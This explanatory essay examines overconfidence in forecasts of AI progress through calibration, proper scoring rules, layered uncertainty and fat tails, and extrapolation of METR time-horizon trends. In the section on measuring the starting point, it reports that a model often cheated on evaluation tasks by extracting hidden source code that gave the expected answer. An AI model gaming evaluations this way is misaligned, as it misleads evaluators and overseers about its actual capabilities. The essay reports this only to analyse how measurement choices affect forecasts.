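# Overconfidence in Forecasts of AI Progress: Layered Uncertainty, Fat Tails and the Calibration Record

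## What makes a forecast of AI progress overconfident

A forecast of AI progress is a prediction of how capable AI systems will be, how widely people will use them, or when they will pass some milestone. Researchers, companies, governments and online forecasting communities make these forecasts and use them to decide how much to invest or how soon to prepare. A careful forecaster gives a range as well as a best guess. A forecast is overconfident when its range is narrower than the forecaster's evidence and past record justify. Someone who is sure that AI will stall can be just as overconfident as someone who is sure that it will remake the economy within three years.

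### Centre and width

A forecaster might predict the best score that any AI system will reach on a benchmark (a standard test for AI systems) by the end of next year. A full forecast spreads 100% probability over the possible scores. The median is the score with half the probability on either side. An 80% interval is a range that the forecaster gives an 80% chance of containing the outcome, usually with 10% left at each end, and a 90% interval leaves 5% at each end. The far ends of this spread are the tails. If the forecaster uses a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a median of 60 points and a standard deviation of 10, the 80% interval runs from about 47 to 73 and the 90% interval from about 44 to 76.

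This forecast can be wrong in its centre or in its width. Bias is an error in the centre that tends to go in the same direction, while overconfidence is a width that is too narrow. Suppose the outcomes of many such questions scatter around 60 with a standard deviation of 10. A biased forecaster who gets the width right but puts the centre at 46 has a 90% interval of 30 to 62. About 60% of the outcomes land inside it, and nearly all the misses are above it. An overconfident forecaster who puts the centre at 60 but halves the standard deviation has a 90% interval of 52 to 68. About 59% of the outcomes land inside it, and the misses are split evenly between high and low.

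The two hit rates are almost the same, but the faults can be told apart by the side on which the misses fall. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) describes a simple check: for each forecast, note what share of its probability lay below the actual outcome, then draw a histogram of those shares. Good forecasts produce a flat histogram. Ranges that are too narrow often give a U shape, with outcomes piled up at both ends, while ranges that are too wide give a hump in the middle and bias gives a slope towards one side. The check can miss faults, however. The same paper discusses an example in which three kinds of faulty forecast, mixed together, produce an almost flat histogram.

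Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If a forecaster is well calibrated, things given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside the stated intervals, so 90% intervals should have 90% coverage. Sharpness is how narrow a forecast distribution is, whether or not it is right.

A forecaster can achieve good coverage just by giving wide ranges. Answering "between 0 and 100" to every benchmark question is always correct but uninformative. Gneiting and colleagues simulated four artificial forecasters over 10,000 rounds, and all four had 90% intervals that contained between 89.5% and 90.7% of the outcomes. But the forecaster who used all the current information needed intervals only 3.29 units wide on average, while the one who relied on the long-run record alone needed 4.65. The researchers advise making forecasts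 as sharp, or narrow, as possible subject to calibration, and this is also the right standard for AI. Widening a range improves a forecast only if the narrower range claimed knowledge that the forecaster lacked.

Psychologists have used "overconfidence" to mean several things. In *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, Moore and Healy distinguish overestimating one's own performance, wrongly ranking oneself above others, and "overprecision", which is excessive certainty that one's beliefs are accurate. Only overprecision concerns how wide a forecast's range is. In the studies they review, people give 90% intervals for quantities such as the length of the Nile, and those intervals contain the correct value less than half the time.

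In *Overconfidence in Probability Distributions*, Soll, Palley and colleagues (2023) asked people to estimate the distributions of everyday quantities such as commuting times. Participants knew they were unsure, but the distributions they drew were only about as spread out as the real ones. To be calibrated, the distributions needed to be wider, because someone who might be wrong about the average commute should allow for that as well as for the differences between commuters. These questions were not about AI, and a professional forecaster may do better, but it is easy to make the same mistake with a trend line by allowing for the scatter of points around the line and forgetting that the line itself may be wrong.

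### Scoring rules

Coverage ignores sharpness, so people who compare forecasters usually turn to a scoring rule, a formula that converts a forecast and an outcome into a number. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, review the main ones. For a yes-or-no question, let p be the stated probability of "yes", and let y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The Brier score is

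(p − y)²

and the log score is

−ln(probability given to what actually happened).

Lower is better for both. (Some authors flip the sign: Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, have forecasters maximise their score.)

Suppose two forecasters are asked whether any AI system will exceed 90% on a particular benchmark by December 31. Forecaster A gives a probability of 95% and forecaster B gives 70%.

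| | Brier score if yes | Brier score if no | Log score if yes | Log score if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (95%) | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| B (70%) | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 1.20 |

Suppose forecaster A gives an event a 95% chance and forecaster B gives it 70%. If the event happens, A gets the better Brier and log scores, but that doesn't make A the better forecaster. If events of this kind happen 70% of the time, A will average 0.27 on the Brier score and B 0.21, where lower is better. On the log score, A will average 0.93 and B 0.61. If they happen 95% of the time, A's forecast was accurate and B's was too low. The two will average the same Brier score if such events happen 82.5% of the time, which is halfway between their forecasts.

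Both rules are proper, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the probability he believes. Under the Brier score, someone who believes the chance is q but states p expects a score of q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which simplifies to q(1 − q) + (p − q)². The first term does not depend on p, and the second is zero only when p equals q.

Scoring forecasts by their absolute distance from the outcome, |p − y|, rewards overconfidence. A forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely expects a penalty of 0.7(1 − p) + 0.3p for announcing probability p. This penalty falls as p rises, so the forecaster minimizes it by announcing 100%.

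For a numerical outcome such as a benchmark score or a sum of money, the log score uses the probability density at the outcome. The main alternative is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS:

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx

Here y is the outcome, F(x) is the probability the forecaster gave to a result of x or less, and the second term is 1 when x is at or above y and 0 when it is below. The formula treats each possible threshold x as a separate forecast of whether the outcome will be at or below x, and adds up the Brier scores of those forecasts. The total is in the same units as the quantity being forecast, and when the forecast is a single number, it equals the absolute error.

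The two earlier forecasts are both centred on 60, with standard deviations of 5 and 10. If the outcome is 62, the narrow forecast scores about 1.5 points and the wide one 2.5, where lower is better. If the outcome is 75, the narrow forecast scores 12.2 and the wide one 9.9. The narrow forecast's advantage of about 1 point at 62 is smaller than its disadvantage of 2.3 points at 75, so being too narrow hurts the score more when the forecast is wrong than it helps when the forecast is right.

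How much a confident miss hurts a forecaster's score depends on the scoring rule. On a yes-or-no question, the worst possible Brier score is 1. The log score has no limit. If the answer is no, the penalty is 4.6 for a forecast of 99% and infinite for a forecast of 100%. A researcher at Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, pointed to this difference when two of the platform's combined forecasts scored about the same on AI questions under the CRPS but further apart under the log score. The one that did worse under the log score pushes the crowd's forecast towards the extremes. Waghmare and Ziegel add that proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data, so choosing a rule partly means choosing which errors matter.

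### What a single miss can show

About one in ten of a calibrated forecaster's 90% intervals will miss the true value, so a single miss is weak evidence of overconfidence, especially when a critic went looking for one.

If a forecaster gives four 90% intervals on independent questions, a single miss is little evidence of overconfidence, but two or more misses are strong evidence. A well-calibrated forecaster has no misses 66% of the time (0.9⁴), exactly one 29% of the time, and two or more about 5% of the time. A forecaster whose "90%" intervals contain the truth only half the time, roughly what the trivia studies found, has exactly one miss 25% of the time and two or more 69% of the time.

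The 5% figure assumes that the questions are independent. But questions about AI in the same year share causes, and one unexpectedly strong model can push several benchmarks past everyone's range at once. In the extreme case, where a single surprise decides all four questions, a calibrated forecaster has a 10% chance of two or more misses.

Weather forecasters mostly avoid this problem because they have so many forecasts to test. Gneiting and colleagues, for example, tested methods for predicting wind speed on 5,136 forecasts from a single site. AI forecasters have far fewer questions to learn from. Metaculus once analysed 64 yes-or-no questions about AI, on which its community had a Brier score of 0.207. Always answering 50% would have scored 0.25, and lower is better. In a simulation that assumed the community's probabilities were perfectly calibrated, the score was still worse than 0.207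 nearly a quarter of the time, so a middling score can result from hard questions alone.

### Deep uncertainty and fat tails

Unlike in the cases so far, there is often no agreed distribution for the forecaster to find. Deep uncertainty means that people do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model or the probabilities to put into it. RAND's *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* gives a similar definition for policy analysts.

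Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, place forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across nearly all cognitive work) in this category. Language models drafted most of the report, which is also from RAND, and human researchers directed and checked the work. They note that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timing. A forecaster can still write down a probability distribution, but one computed from a single model leaves out the chance that the model is wrong, which matters most in the tails.

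A fat-tailed distribution gives extreme outcomes more probability than a normal distribution with the same mean and variance. Under a normal distribution, an outcome more than four standard deviations above the mean has a chance of about 1 in 32,000. Under one common fat-tailed alternative (Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, rescaled to the same variance), the chance is about 1 in 320. Two forecasters could therefore agree on the mean and standard deviation but assign probabilities to an extreme outcome that differ by a factor of a hundred.

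A power-law tail is a fat tail in which the chance of exceeding t falls in proportion to 1/tᵃ for some fixed a. If a is 1, doubling t halves the chance, so if there is a 20% chance that something takes more than 20 years, there is a 10% chance that it takes more than 40 and a 5% chance that it takes more than 80. The mean is infinite when a is 1 or less, and the variance is infinite when a is 2 or less. The median and the 90% interval are still finite, which is one reason to state forecasts in those terms.

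### Three things that people forecast

A forecast of AI progress usually predicts a benchmark score on a fixed date, a real-world quantity such as an AI company's revenue in a given year, or the date on which AI reaches some threshold. The type of forecast determines how soon anyone can check it.

Benchmark forecasts are the easiest to check. Anyone can look up the best score on the forecast date and grade the forecast within a year or two, as recent forecasting contests have done. Forecasts of revenue, investment or adoption also have a set date, but the figures may arrive late and companies may count them differently. These forecasts are closer to what most people care about, since a system can do very well on a benchmark even if few customers would pay for it.

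Date forecasts are different because the question has no fixed closing day. Suppose a forecaster gives a 90% interval of 2028 to 2060 for some threshold. If AI reaches the threshold in 2027, the forecast is immediately known to have missed. If it doesn't, the interval may stay open for decades. An interval of 2027 to 2029, by contrast, will be resolved by the end of 2029. Narrow date forecasts are therefore scored sooner than wide ones, which can go untested for most of a career. Forecasters can split a date forecast into yes-or-no questions ("by the end of 2027?", "by the end of 2028?") and score each as it falls due. This gives earlier feedback, but ten such questions are far from ten independent tests because the answers all depend on a single event.

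There is no resolved case for AGI itself, so the obvious substitute is a forecaster's record on questions that have closed. Sarma and colleagues warn against relying on that record too heavily, because someone may be well calibrated about whether a system will score above 90% on a named test by next year but poorly calibrated about when machines will match human intelligence in general. Metaculus accepted a similar limit for its own AI questions, which range from laboratory funding to export bans, but argued that a forecaster who is badly wrong about things like access to hardware is unlikely to get the date of AGI right.

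## How layers of uncertainty widen a forecast and thicken its tails

A forecaster's range can be too narrow because it leaves out a source of error, treats a guessed spread as exact, or relies on a wrong model. Leaving out a source of error makes ordinary misses far more common than the forecaster expects, while treating the spread as exact mostly makes the forecaster underestimate the chance of extreme outcomes. Relying on a wrong model can cause either problem.

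### Leaving out sources of error

A layer of uncertainty is one separate source of doubt in a forecast, such as measurement error or doubt about whether a trend will last. When the errors from different layers are independent, their variances add (the variance is the square of the standard deviation):

total variance = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₖ²

Suppose six layers each independently shift a benchmark score by a normally distributed amount with a standard deviation of 4 points. The total standard deviation is 4 × √6, or about 9.8 points, which is 2.45 times that of a single layer. A forecaster with a median of 60 who counts only one layer gives a 90% interval of 53 to 67, but the correct interval is 44 to 76. The forecaster's interval contains the outcome only about 50% of the time. That is roughly how often people's 90% intervals contain the answer in the trivia studies that Moore and Healy review.

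The coverage rises as the forecaster counts more of the layers:

| Layers counted, out of six | Stated spread as a share of the true spread | Coverage of the 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 50% |
| 2 | 58% | 66% |
| 3 | 71% | 76% |
| 4 | 82% | 82% |
| 5 | 91% | 87% |
| 6 | 100% | 90% |

Forgetting one layer out of six lowers coverage by only about 3 points, so a forecaster doesn't need a complete list of layers but does need the largest ones. If one layer has three times the spread of each of the other five, a forecaster who counts only that layer still gets 81% coverage.

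The assumption that the layers are independent matters more. If each pair of the six equal layers has a correlation of 0.3, the errors tend to push the outcome in the same direction, and the total standard deviation rises from 2.45 to 3.87 times that of a single layer. The forecaster who counts only one layer then gets 33% coverage. Errors that tend to cancel would instead lower the total standard deviation and raise coverage.

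The sum of independent normal errors is also normal, so leaving out layers makes a forecast too narrow but doesn't give the outcomes a fat tail. The forecaster may still think he sees one. If he counts only one layer out of six, 22% of outcomes land more than three of his stated standard deviations from his median, when he expected 0.3%. He may conclude that extreme events are common when his standard deviation was just too small.

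### Errors about errors

A forecaster who remembers every layer still has to estimate how large each one is, and those estimates can be wrong too. Taleb (2012), in *The Future Has Thicker Tails than the Past*, applies this thought repeatedly: if a forecast needs an error rate, the error rate needs its own error rate, and so on. (Taleb is a former options trader who writes about extreme events.)

His simplest example has one layer of doubt. A forecaster believes that an outcome follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.5. The chance that it lands more than 6 above the mean, which is four standard deviations, is about 1 in 32,000. Now suppose the standard deviation is equally likely to be 1.2 or 1.8. Its average is still 1.5, but the chance is about 1 in 3.5 million in the first case and 1 in 2,300 in the second. These average about 1 in 4,700, nearly seven times the original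 figure. The smaller standard deviation does little to offset the larger one, because the original chance was already close to zero and had little room to fall.

The general version starts with a normal distribution with a known centre and standard deviation σ, then applies n layers of uncertainty. Each layer multiplies the standard deviation by either 1 + e or 1 − e, with even odds. This gives 2ⁿ equally likely paths, and the forecast is the average of 2ⁿ normal distributions with the same centre but different spreads.

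The variance follows from averaging the squares. The average of (1 + e)² and (1 − e)² is 1 + e², so each layer multiplies the variance by that amount:

variance = σ²(1 + e²)ⁿ

Kurtosis is a common measure of how fat the tails are. It is the average fourth power of the distance from the mean, divided by the square of the variance, and it equals 3 for any normal distribution. The average of (1 + e)⁴ and (1 − e)⁴ is 1 + 6e² + e⁴, which gives

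kurtosis = 3 × [(1 + 6e² + e⁴) / (1 + e²)²]ⁿ

The fraction is greater than 1 whenever e is between 0 and 1, so doubt about the spread always fattens the tails in this model. With e = 0.1 and five layers, the variance rises by only 5%, while the kurtosis rises from 3 to about 3.6. The chance of an outcome more than three original standard deviations above the centre rises from 0.135% to 0.37%, or about 2.7 times as high.

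The multiplier grows quickly further out, as Taleb's figures show:

| Doubt per layer | Layers | Beyond 3σ | Beyond 5σ | Beyond 10σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e = 0.01 | 5 | 1.02 times | 1.16 times | 7 times |
| e = 0.01 | 25 | 1.09 times | 1.94 times | 3,347 times |
| e = 0.1 | 5 | 2.7 times | 146 times | 1.1 trillion times |
| e = 0.1 | 25 | 8.6 times | 5,321 times | 3.6 × 10¹⁸ times |

(Anyone who looks these up in Taleb (2020), in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, will find the captions for e = 0.01 and e = 0.1 the wrong way round. A direct calculation confirms the order given here.)

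Even the largest multipliers leave the most extreme outcomes very unlikely. A normal distribution gives an outcome beyond ten standard deviations a chance of less than 1 in 10²³, and multiplying that by a trillion still leaves about 1 in 120 billion. The multipliers at three and five standard deviations matter more for a forecaster, because outcomes like those might occur.

### Constant and shrinking doubt

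If e stays the same at every layer, (1 + e²)ⁿ grows without limit as layers are added, and so does the variance. Taleb points out that this is true even if e is 0.001%. He concludes that a forecaster with no reason to think the higher-order errors shrink should use distributions with infinite variance, such as power laws, whatever the past data look like.

This is correct for infinitely many layers but weaker as advice. For any finite number of layers, the variance and kurtosis are finite. With e = 0.1, doubling the variance takes 70 layers, and with e = 0.001%, it takes about seven billion.

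The results are much less extreme if the doubt shrinks from layer to layer. In Taleb's example, e starts at 0.2 and each layer's doubt is 90% of the one before. Even with infinitely many layers, the variance only reaches about 1.23σ² (he prints 1.28, but multiplying out his formula gives 1.23). The standard deviation is then 11% larger than the original, and the kurtosis is about 6.5, so the tails are fatter than a normal distribution's. The variance stays finite only if the squares of the successive e's have a finite sum. Doubts of 0.1, 0.1/√2, 0.1/√3 and so on keep shrinking, but too slowly to stop the variance from growing without limit.

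The phrase "errors about errors" also doesn't quite match the formula. Suppose a forecaster thinks his spread, σ, could be off by 10%, and that the 10% could itself be off by 10%. Taken literally, this means the true spread is σ(1 ± 0.1(1 ± 0.1)), which lies between 0.89σ and 1.11σ. Even if the layers continue forever, the spread stays between 0.888σ and 1.112σ, and the variance rises by about 1% in total. Taleb also considers this nested version and finds that its effect is very mild.

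The explosive version makes a stronger assumption, that each new layer shifts the whole spread by another 10%. That makes sense if each layer is a separate reason to doubt the spread. For example, a forecaster might have estimated the spread from a short record and also suspect that conditions have changed since. But forecasters don't have infinitely many such reasons, and repeating "and I could be wrong about that too" doesn't create new ones.

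In *The Regress of Uncertainty and the Forecasting Paradox*, Taleb and Cirillo (2025) make the stronger claim that ignorance about our own ignorance inevitably thickens the tails, so that the future is "structurally more extreme than the past". They see direct implications for risk management, scientific modelling and AI safety. It is fair to say that the tails inevitably thicken, at least when the centre is known, but this doesn't tell us by how much. With five layers of uncertainty at e = 0.01, the kurtosis rises only from 3 to 3.006, too small a change to notice in practice.

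### What happens to the 90% interval

Layered uncertainty only slightly reduces how often a 90% interval contains the outcome. With e = 0.1 and five layers, the original interval still contains it about 89% of the time. With e = 0.5, the true spread could be anywhere from 3% to 760% of the stated one, but the coverage is still about 88%. An 80% interval covers more than its stated share, about 84% with e = 0.5.

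This happens because the stated spread is still right on average. With e = 0.5, the true spread is below the stated one on 26 of the 32 paths, and far above it on most of the other six. When the true spread is smaller than stated, more outcomes than expected land inside the interval, which offsets most of the extra misses when the true spread is larger. The average distance between the centre and the outcome stays the same, whatever e and n are.

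Taleb shows that making the standard deviation of a normal distribution slightly uncertain raises the density within about 0.66 standard deviations of the centre and beyond about 2.13, and lowers it in between. An 80% interval ends at 1.28 standard deviations and a 90% interval at 1.64, both in the region that loses probability. Some of that probability moves towards the centre and some moves out to the tails, so the share inside either interval changes little.

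More layers don't change this. After 20 layers at e = 0.5, the average spread is still σ, but the median spread is less than 6% of σ. Most outcomes would land very close to the centre, and a rare few would land extremely far away.

If a forecaster knows the centre and the stated spread is right on average, uncertainty about the true spread can't reduce the coverage of a 90% interval below about 79%. Coverage is lowest when there is a 45% chance that the true spread is 2.2 times the stated one and a 55% chance that it is zero. Uncertainty about the spread alone therefore can't explain 90% intervals that miss half the time.

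One might object that assuming the stated spread is right on average already determines the result. Suppose instead that each layer multiplies or divides the spread by 1.5, so that the stated spread is the median of the possible values. Five such layers reduce the coverage to 79%, and a huge number would bring it close to 50%. But after five layers the average true spread is already about 1.5 times the stated one, so the forecaster's range is too narrow on average, as it was when he left out sources of error.

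Doubt about the centre is far more damaging. Taleb holds the centre fixed and calls this an artificial feature of the analysis. If the forecaster's centre has an error with standard deviation t, the total variance is σ² + t². The coverage of the forecaster's 90% interval then drops to 76% when t equals σ, and to 50% when t is about 2.2σ. The forecaster has left out this further layer of error, which people also ignored in the commuting study by Soll and colleagues.

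Uncertainty about a forecast's centre doesn't always fatten its tails. Taleb notes that making the centre uncertain as well as the spread can produce two peaks and lower the kurtosis. If the centre is equally likely to be two standard deviations too high or too low, the kurtosis is 1.7, compared with 3 for a normal distribution, but a 90% interval that ignores this uncertainty contains the outcome only 36% of the time.

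| What the forecaster missed | Coverage of the stated 90% interval | Kurtosis of the outcomes | Chance of landing more than 3 stated standard deviations away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90% | 3 | 0.3% |
| Five of six equal layers | 50% | 3 | 22% |
| Doubt about the spread (e = 0.1, five layers) | 89% | 3.6 | 0.7% |
| Doubt about the spread (e = 0.5, five layers) | 88% | 36 | 6% |
| Centre two standard deviations too high or too low | 36% | 1.7 | 16% |

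A forecaster whose intervals miss the outcome half the time should therefore look first for sources of error left out of the forecast or a central estimate that is off. Uncertainty about the spread is worth attention when the far tails matter, as they do for an insurer or a government planning for disasters.

### When the model may be wrong

The calculations so far keep the basic shape of the forecast and change its parameters. But a forecaster could also have the wrong model altogether. If X is some event, then

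P(X) = P(X | model right) × P(model right) + P(X | model wrong) × P(model wrong)

*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2010) uses this standard identity of probability theory to criticise very small estimates of the risk of a catastrophe. When an expert calculates that a disaster has a one-in-a-billion chance, that number is only the first conditional probability, the chance of disaster if the theory, the model and the arithmetic are all sound. The chance of a flaw in one of them is usually far greater than one in a billion.

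The same thing happens in less dramatic forecasts. Suppose a trend line gives a benchmark score a normal distribution with a median of 60 and a standard deviation of 5. The chance of a score below 45 is then 0.135%. The forecaster is 90% confident that the trend will hold. If it doesn't, he thinks there is a 20% chance of a score below 45. The overall chance is

0.00135 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.0212

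or about 2.1%, which is 16 times the model's figure. About 94% of this comes from the second term. Collecting more data to sharpen the trend line would barely help, since the answer would be 2% even if the model gave the event no chance at all.

The formula also limits how confident a forecaster can be that something will happen. If a model gives an event a 99.9% chance, a forecaster who is 90% confident in the model should give the event a lower chance. The forecast should be about 96% if the event would have a 60% chance with the model wrong.

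The weak point is P(X | model wrong), which the forecaster has to guess because the model, by definition, can't supply it. Changing the guess from 20% to 5% lowers the overall chance of a score below 45 to 0.6%, and changing it to 50% raises the chance to 5.1%. The formula still requires judgment, but it shows which judgment most affects the answer. Reporting 0.135% also requires judgment, because it assumes the model has no chance of being wrong in a way that matters.

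Model failure can reduce coverage as well as fatten tails. Suppose a 90% interval covers 90% of outcomes when the model is right but only 30% when it is wrong. If the model is right nine times out of ten, overall coverage is 84%. Coverage would fall to 50% if the model were wrong two times out of three. That failure rate is high, but perhaps plausible for long-range forecasts of a new technology.

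A forecaster who is usually right about the spread but occasionally wrong by a huge factor faces much fatter tails than one who is often wrong by a little. Taleb compares two ways of making the variance uncertain while keeping its average the same. If the variance has even odds of being high or low, the kurtosis is at most 6, twice that of a normal distribution. If the variance has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being a thousand times its average and is otherwise zero, the kurtosis is 3,000.

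### Where the regress can stop

Taleb lets forecasters stop adding layers of uncertainty at any point, provided they openly declare the stopping point as an assumption, not something the data established. Forecasters who took the regress argument literally could never finish a forecast, because they could always add another layer.

A Bayesian statistician might reply that no regress is needed, because any number of layers reduces to one probability distribution over the possible spreads. The forecaster can write that distribution down directly and average over it. For example, five layers of doubt at e = 0.1 raise the variance by as much as a single layer at e = 0.226, and both multiply the chance of an outcome beyond three standard deviations by 2.7. But at five standard deviations, the multiplier is about 40 for the single layer and 146 for the five layers.

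This reply seems mathematically right to me, but it leaves Taleb's main question open, because the forecaster still has to decide how wide the distribution over spreads should be.

 Listing separate reasons for doubt is one way to decide, and the list ends when the reasons run out.

The shape of that distribution also determines whether the tail is a power law. Taleb's book works through several choices. If the variance follows a lognormal distribution (one whose logarithm is normal), the forecast has fat tails but not power-law tails. If the precision, which is 1 divided by the variance, follows a gamma distribution, the forecast is a Student's t distribution, which does have power-law tails. The lognormal and the gamma can look almost the same over most of their range. They differ in how much probability they give to a precision near zero, meaning an enormous variance, and forecasters rarely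 have data on that. A forecaster who claims that layered doubt implies a power law therefore also has to defend a particular way of modelling the doubt.

### Learning the spread from data

Student's t distribution is also the standard choice when a forecaster has to estimate the spread from a sample. Suppose a forecaster sees n independent draws from a normal distribution with unknown mean and variance, and wants to predict the next draw. Under the usual assumption of no prior information about the mean or variance, the prediction follows a t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom, centred on the sample average and scaled by the sample standard deviation times √(1 + 1/n). The chance of exceeding a distant value x falls roughly in proportion to 1/xⁿ⁻¹, so the tails are fat when n is small and approach those of a normal distribution as n grows.

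A forecaster who ignores this and takes 1.64 sample standard deviations on either side of the average will have intervals that are too narrow:

| Past observations | Half-width needed for 90% coverage, in sample standard deviations | Coverage when using 1.64 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.34 | 79% |
| 10 | 1.92 | 85% |
| 30 | 1.73 | 88% |

With 30 observations, the problem nearly disappears. This looks like a good objection to the regress argument, since it suggests that enough data will remove doubt about the spread.

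Taleb answers that forecasting differs from the sampling problem, in which the forecaster starts out ignorant of the variance and gradually discovers it. Someone forecasting the future starts with a guessed standard deviation and has no sample from the future with which to correct it. Taleb suggests that anything involving a forecast of future states might belong with the cases where doubt stays constant from layer to layer, and that shrinking doubt might apply only to conventional sampling problems.

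The answer is stronger for some forecasts than for others. Someone who predicts benchmark scores every year can compare each forecast with the result and learn how large his errors usually are, but someone who predicts the date of a single unprecedented event gets no such feedback before it happens. Even the annual forecaster learns only about the conditions he has forecast in. If the process changes, 30 old observations may be a poor guide to the new spread, and the table's reassuring last row no longer applies.

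### Doubt in both directions

Layered uncertainty widens a forecast in both directions, so it gives no reason to expect fast or slow progress. In the errors-about-errors model, five layers at e = 0.1 multiply the probability of a score more than three standard deviations above the median by 2.7, and they do the same for a score equally far below it. If a sceptic cites layered uncertainty against a forecast of rapid progress, the same uncertainty also raises the chance that progress will be much faster than forecast.

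A forecaster can still justify a lopsided range, but only with evidence about the direction of the errors. In the benchmark example, he might think a broken trend is much more likely to leave the score below 45 than to push it above 75, perhaps because earlier trends of that kind ended in a plateau. The formula for model failure would then give him a longer lower tail, or a longer upper tail if he instead had evidence that broken trends usually speed up.

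The symmetry also depends on what the forecaster is measuring. Symmetric uncertainty about the yearly rate of progress gives skewed uncertainty about the arrival date, because the date depends on the distance left divided by the rate.

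## The layers inside a forecast of AI progress

When will an AI system complete a task that takes a skilled person a month, or a year? The simplest forecast takes the longest task that today's best system can manage and counts how many times that length has to double:

date = now + D × log₂(target / current)

Here D is the doubling time. The current length comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems on about 230 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR records how long each task takes a person, then fits a curve to each system's success rate as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the fitted success rate is 50%. It measures task difficulty. In a note on the measure's limits, METR (2026), one of its main creators stresses that it isn't how long an AI can work on its own and adds that many readers overstate its precision.

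In February 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the longest measured time horizon, at about 12 hours. If a working month is 167 hours and a working year is 2,000, reaching a one-month horizon would take 3.8 doublings and a one-year horizon 7.4. In January, METR (2026) published three figures for the doubling time, depending on where the trend line starts: 196.5 days for models since 2019, 130.8 days since 2023, and 88.6 days since 2024.

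| Doubling time | One-month task | One-year task |
|---|---|---|
| 88.6 days | 337 days (January 2027) | 654 days (November 2027) |
| 130.8 days | 497 days (June 2027) | 965 days (September 2028) |
| 196.5 days | 746 days (February 2028) | 1,450 days (January 2030) |

These dates are illustrative. The doubling times predate a correction METR made in March 2026, while the 12-hour figure comes after it. The correction lowered the horizons of the strongest models and tended to raise those of the weakest, so the corrected doubling times are probably somewhat longer.

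### Measuring the starting point

A measurement of AI capability can depend heavily on how cheating is scored. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model often cheated, for instance by extracting hidden source code that gave the expected answer. Its 50% time horizon was 11.3 hours (95% interval 5 to 40) if METR counted the cheating as failure, 71 hours (13 to 11,400) if it excluded those attempts, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes.

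At the 131-day doubling time, a system that starts at 11.3 hours reaches one-year tasks in 977 days, compared with 630 days from 71 hours and 378 days from 270 hours. A system at 270 hours would already have passed the one-month target. The decision about how to score cheating therefore moved the date by well over a year. METR considers none of the three starting values robust, however, and other evidence persuaded it that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, so 270 hours was never likely.

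Even if no model cheated, the suite would have too few long tasks. Only 31 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR has timed people on just five of them. The other lengths are estimates. In its March analysis, METR (2026) judged that about 80% of such estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length. No task is longer than 30 hours, so the data show little about where the strongest models start to fail.

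A model's estimated horizon can also fall when its results improve. When METR altered Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The real failures on easy tasks had made the fitted curve flatter, which moved its 50% point to longer tasks. Leaving out the publicly available tasks lowered the estimate to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because this removed five machine-learning tasks on which the model did very well.

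Because the forecast date depends on the logarithm of the time horizon, most of these errors move it by only weeks or months. The March correction cut recent horizons by up to 20%, which is a third of a doubling, or about six weeks at the 131-day rate. Using only private tasks delays the date by 97 days. The Opus 4.6 estimate adds more uncertainty. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives its 95% interval as 5.3 to 66 hours, which spans 3.6 doublings, or 476 days.

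By May, METR was warning on its tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that its task suite could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published an update in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). The update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Longer tasks should help estimate the strongest models' horizons, but they also change what the horizon measures.

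### The rate, and whether it lasts

The choice of start year changes the one-year date by almost 800 days. Statistical uncertainty within a single start year has a smaller effect. For models since 2023, METR's interval of 107 to 161 days changes the date by about 400 days. A forecaster who reports only that interval treats the start year as known.

Forecasters must use judgment to choose a trend's start year, because the data don't determine it. A later start relies on fewer models but describes current methods better, while an earlier one averages over methods that laboratories have dropped. The estimated trend also depends on the tasks used to test the models. When METR enlarged its task suite in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55%, while those of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%.

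A constant doubling time is another assumption. METR prefers an exponential trend because it fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. METR also rejects an S-shaped curve because growth shows no sign of slowing and small changes in the early data would greatly change the estimated ceiling. These are good reasons not to fit a ceiling, but they don't rule one out.

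If each doubling takes r times as long as the one before, n doublings take

D × (1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r)

If the first doubling takes 131 days and each later one takes 0.9 times as long as the one before (r = 0.9), reaching the one-year target takes 707 days, compared with 965 at a constant doubling time. With r = 1.1, it takes 1,335 days. Reaching the one-month target takes 431 days with r = 0.9 and 571 with r = 1.1. These figures are much closer together because the change in doubling time compounds over fewer doublings.

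There is evidence for a bend in each direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data and found that tasks hardly get harder for AI between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. Trend lines that start in 2023 or 2024 include that easy stretch, so they may overstate the pace beyond it. However, OpenAI's o3 had a two-hour horizon when METR added it in April 2025, and the best horizon reached 12 hours about ten months later. That growth was all beyond the easy stretch, and the horizon doubled roughly every four months.

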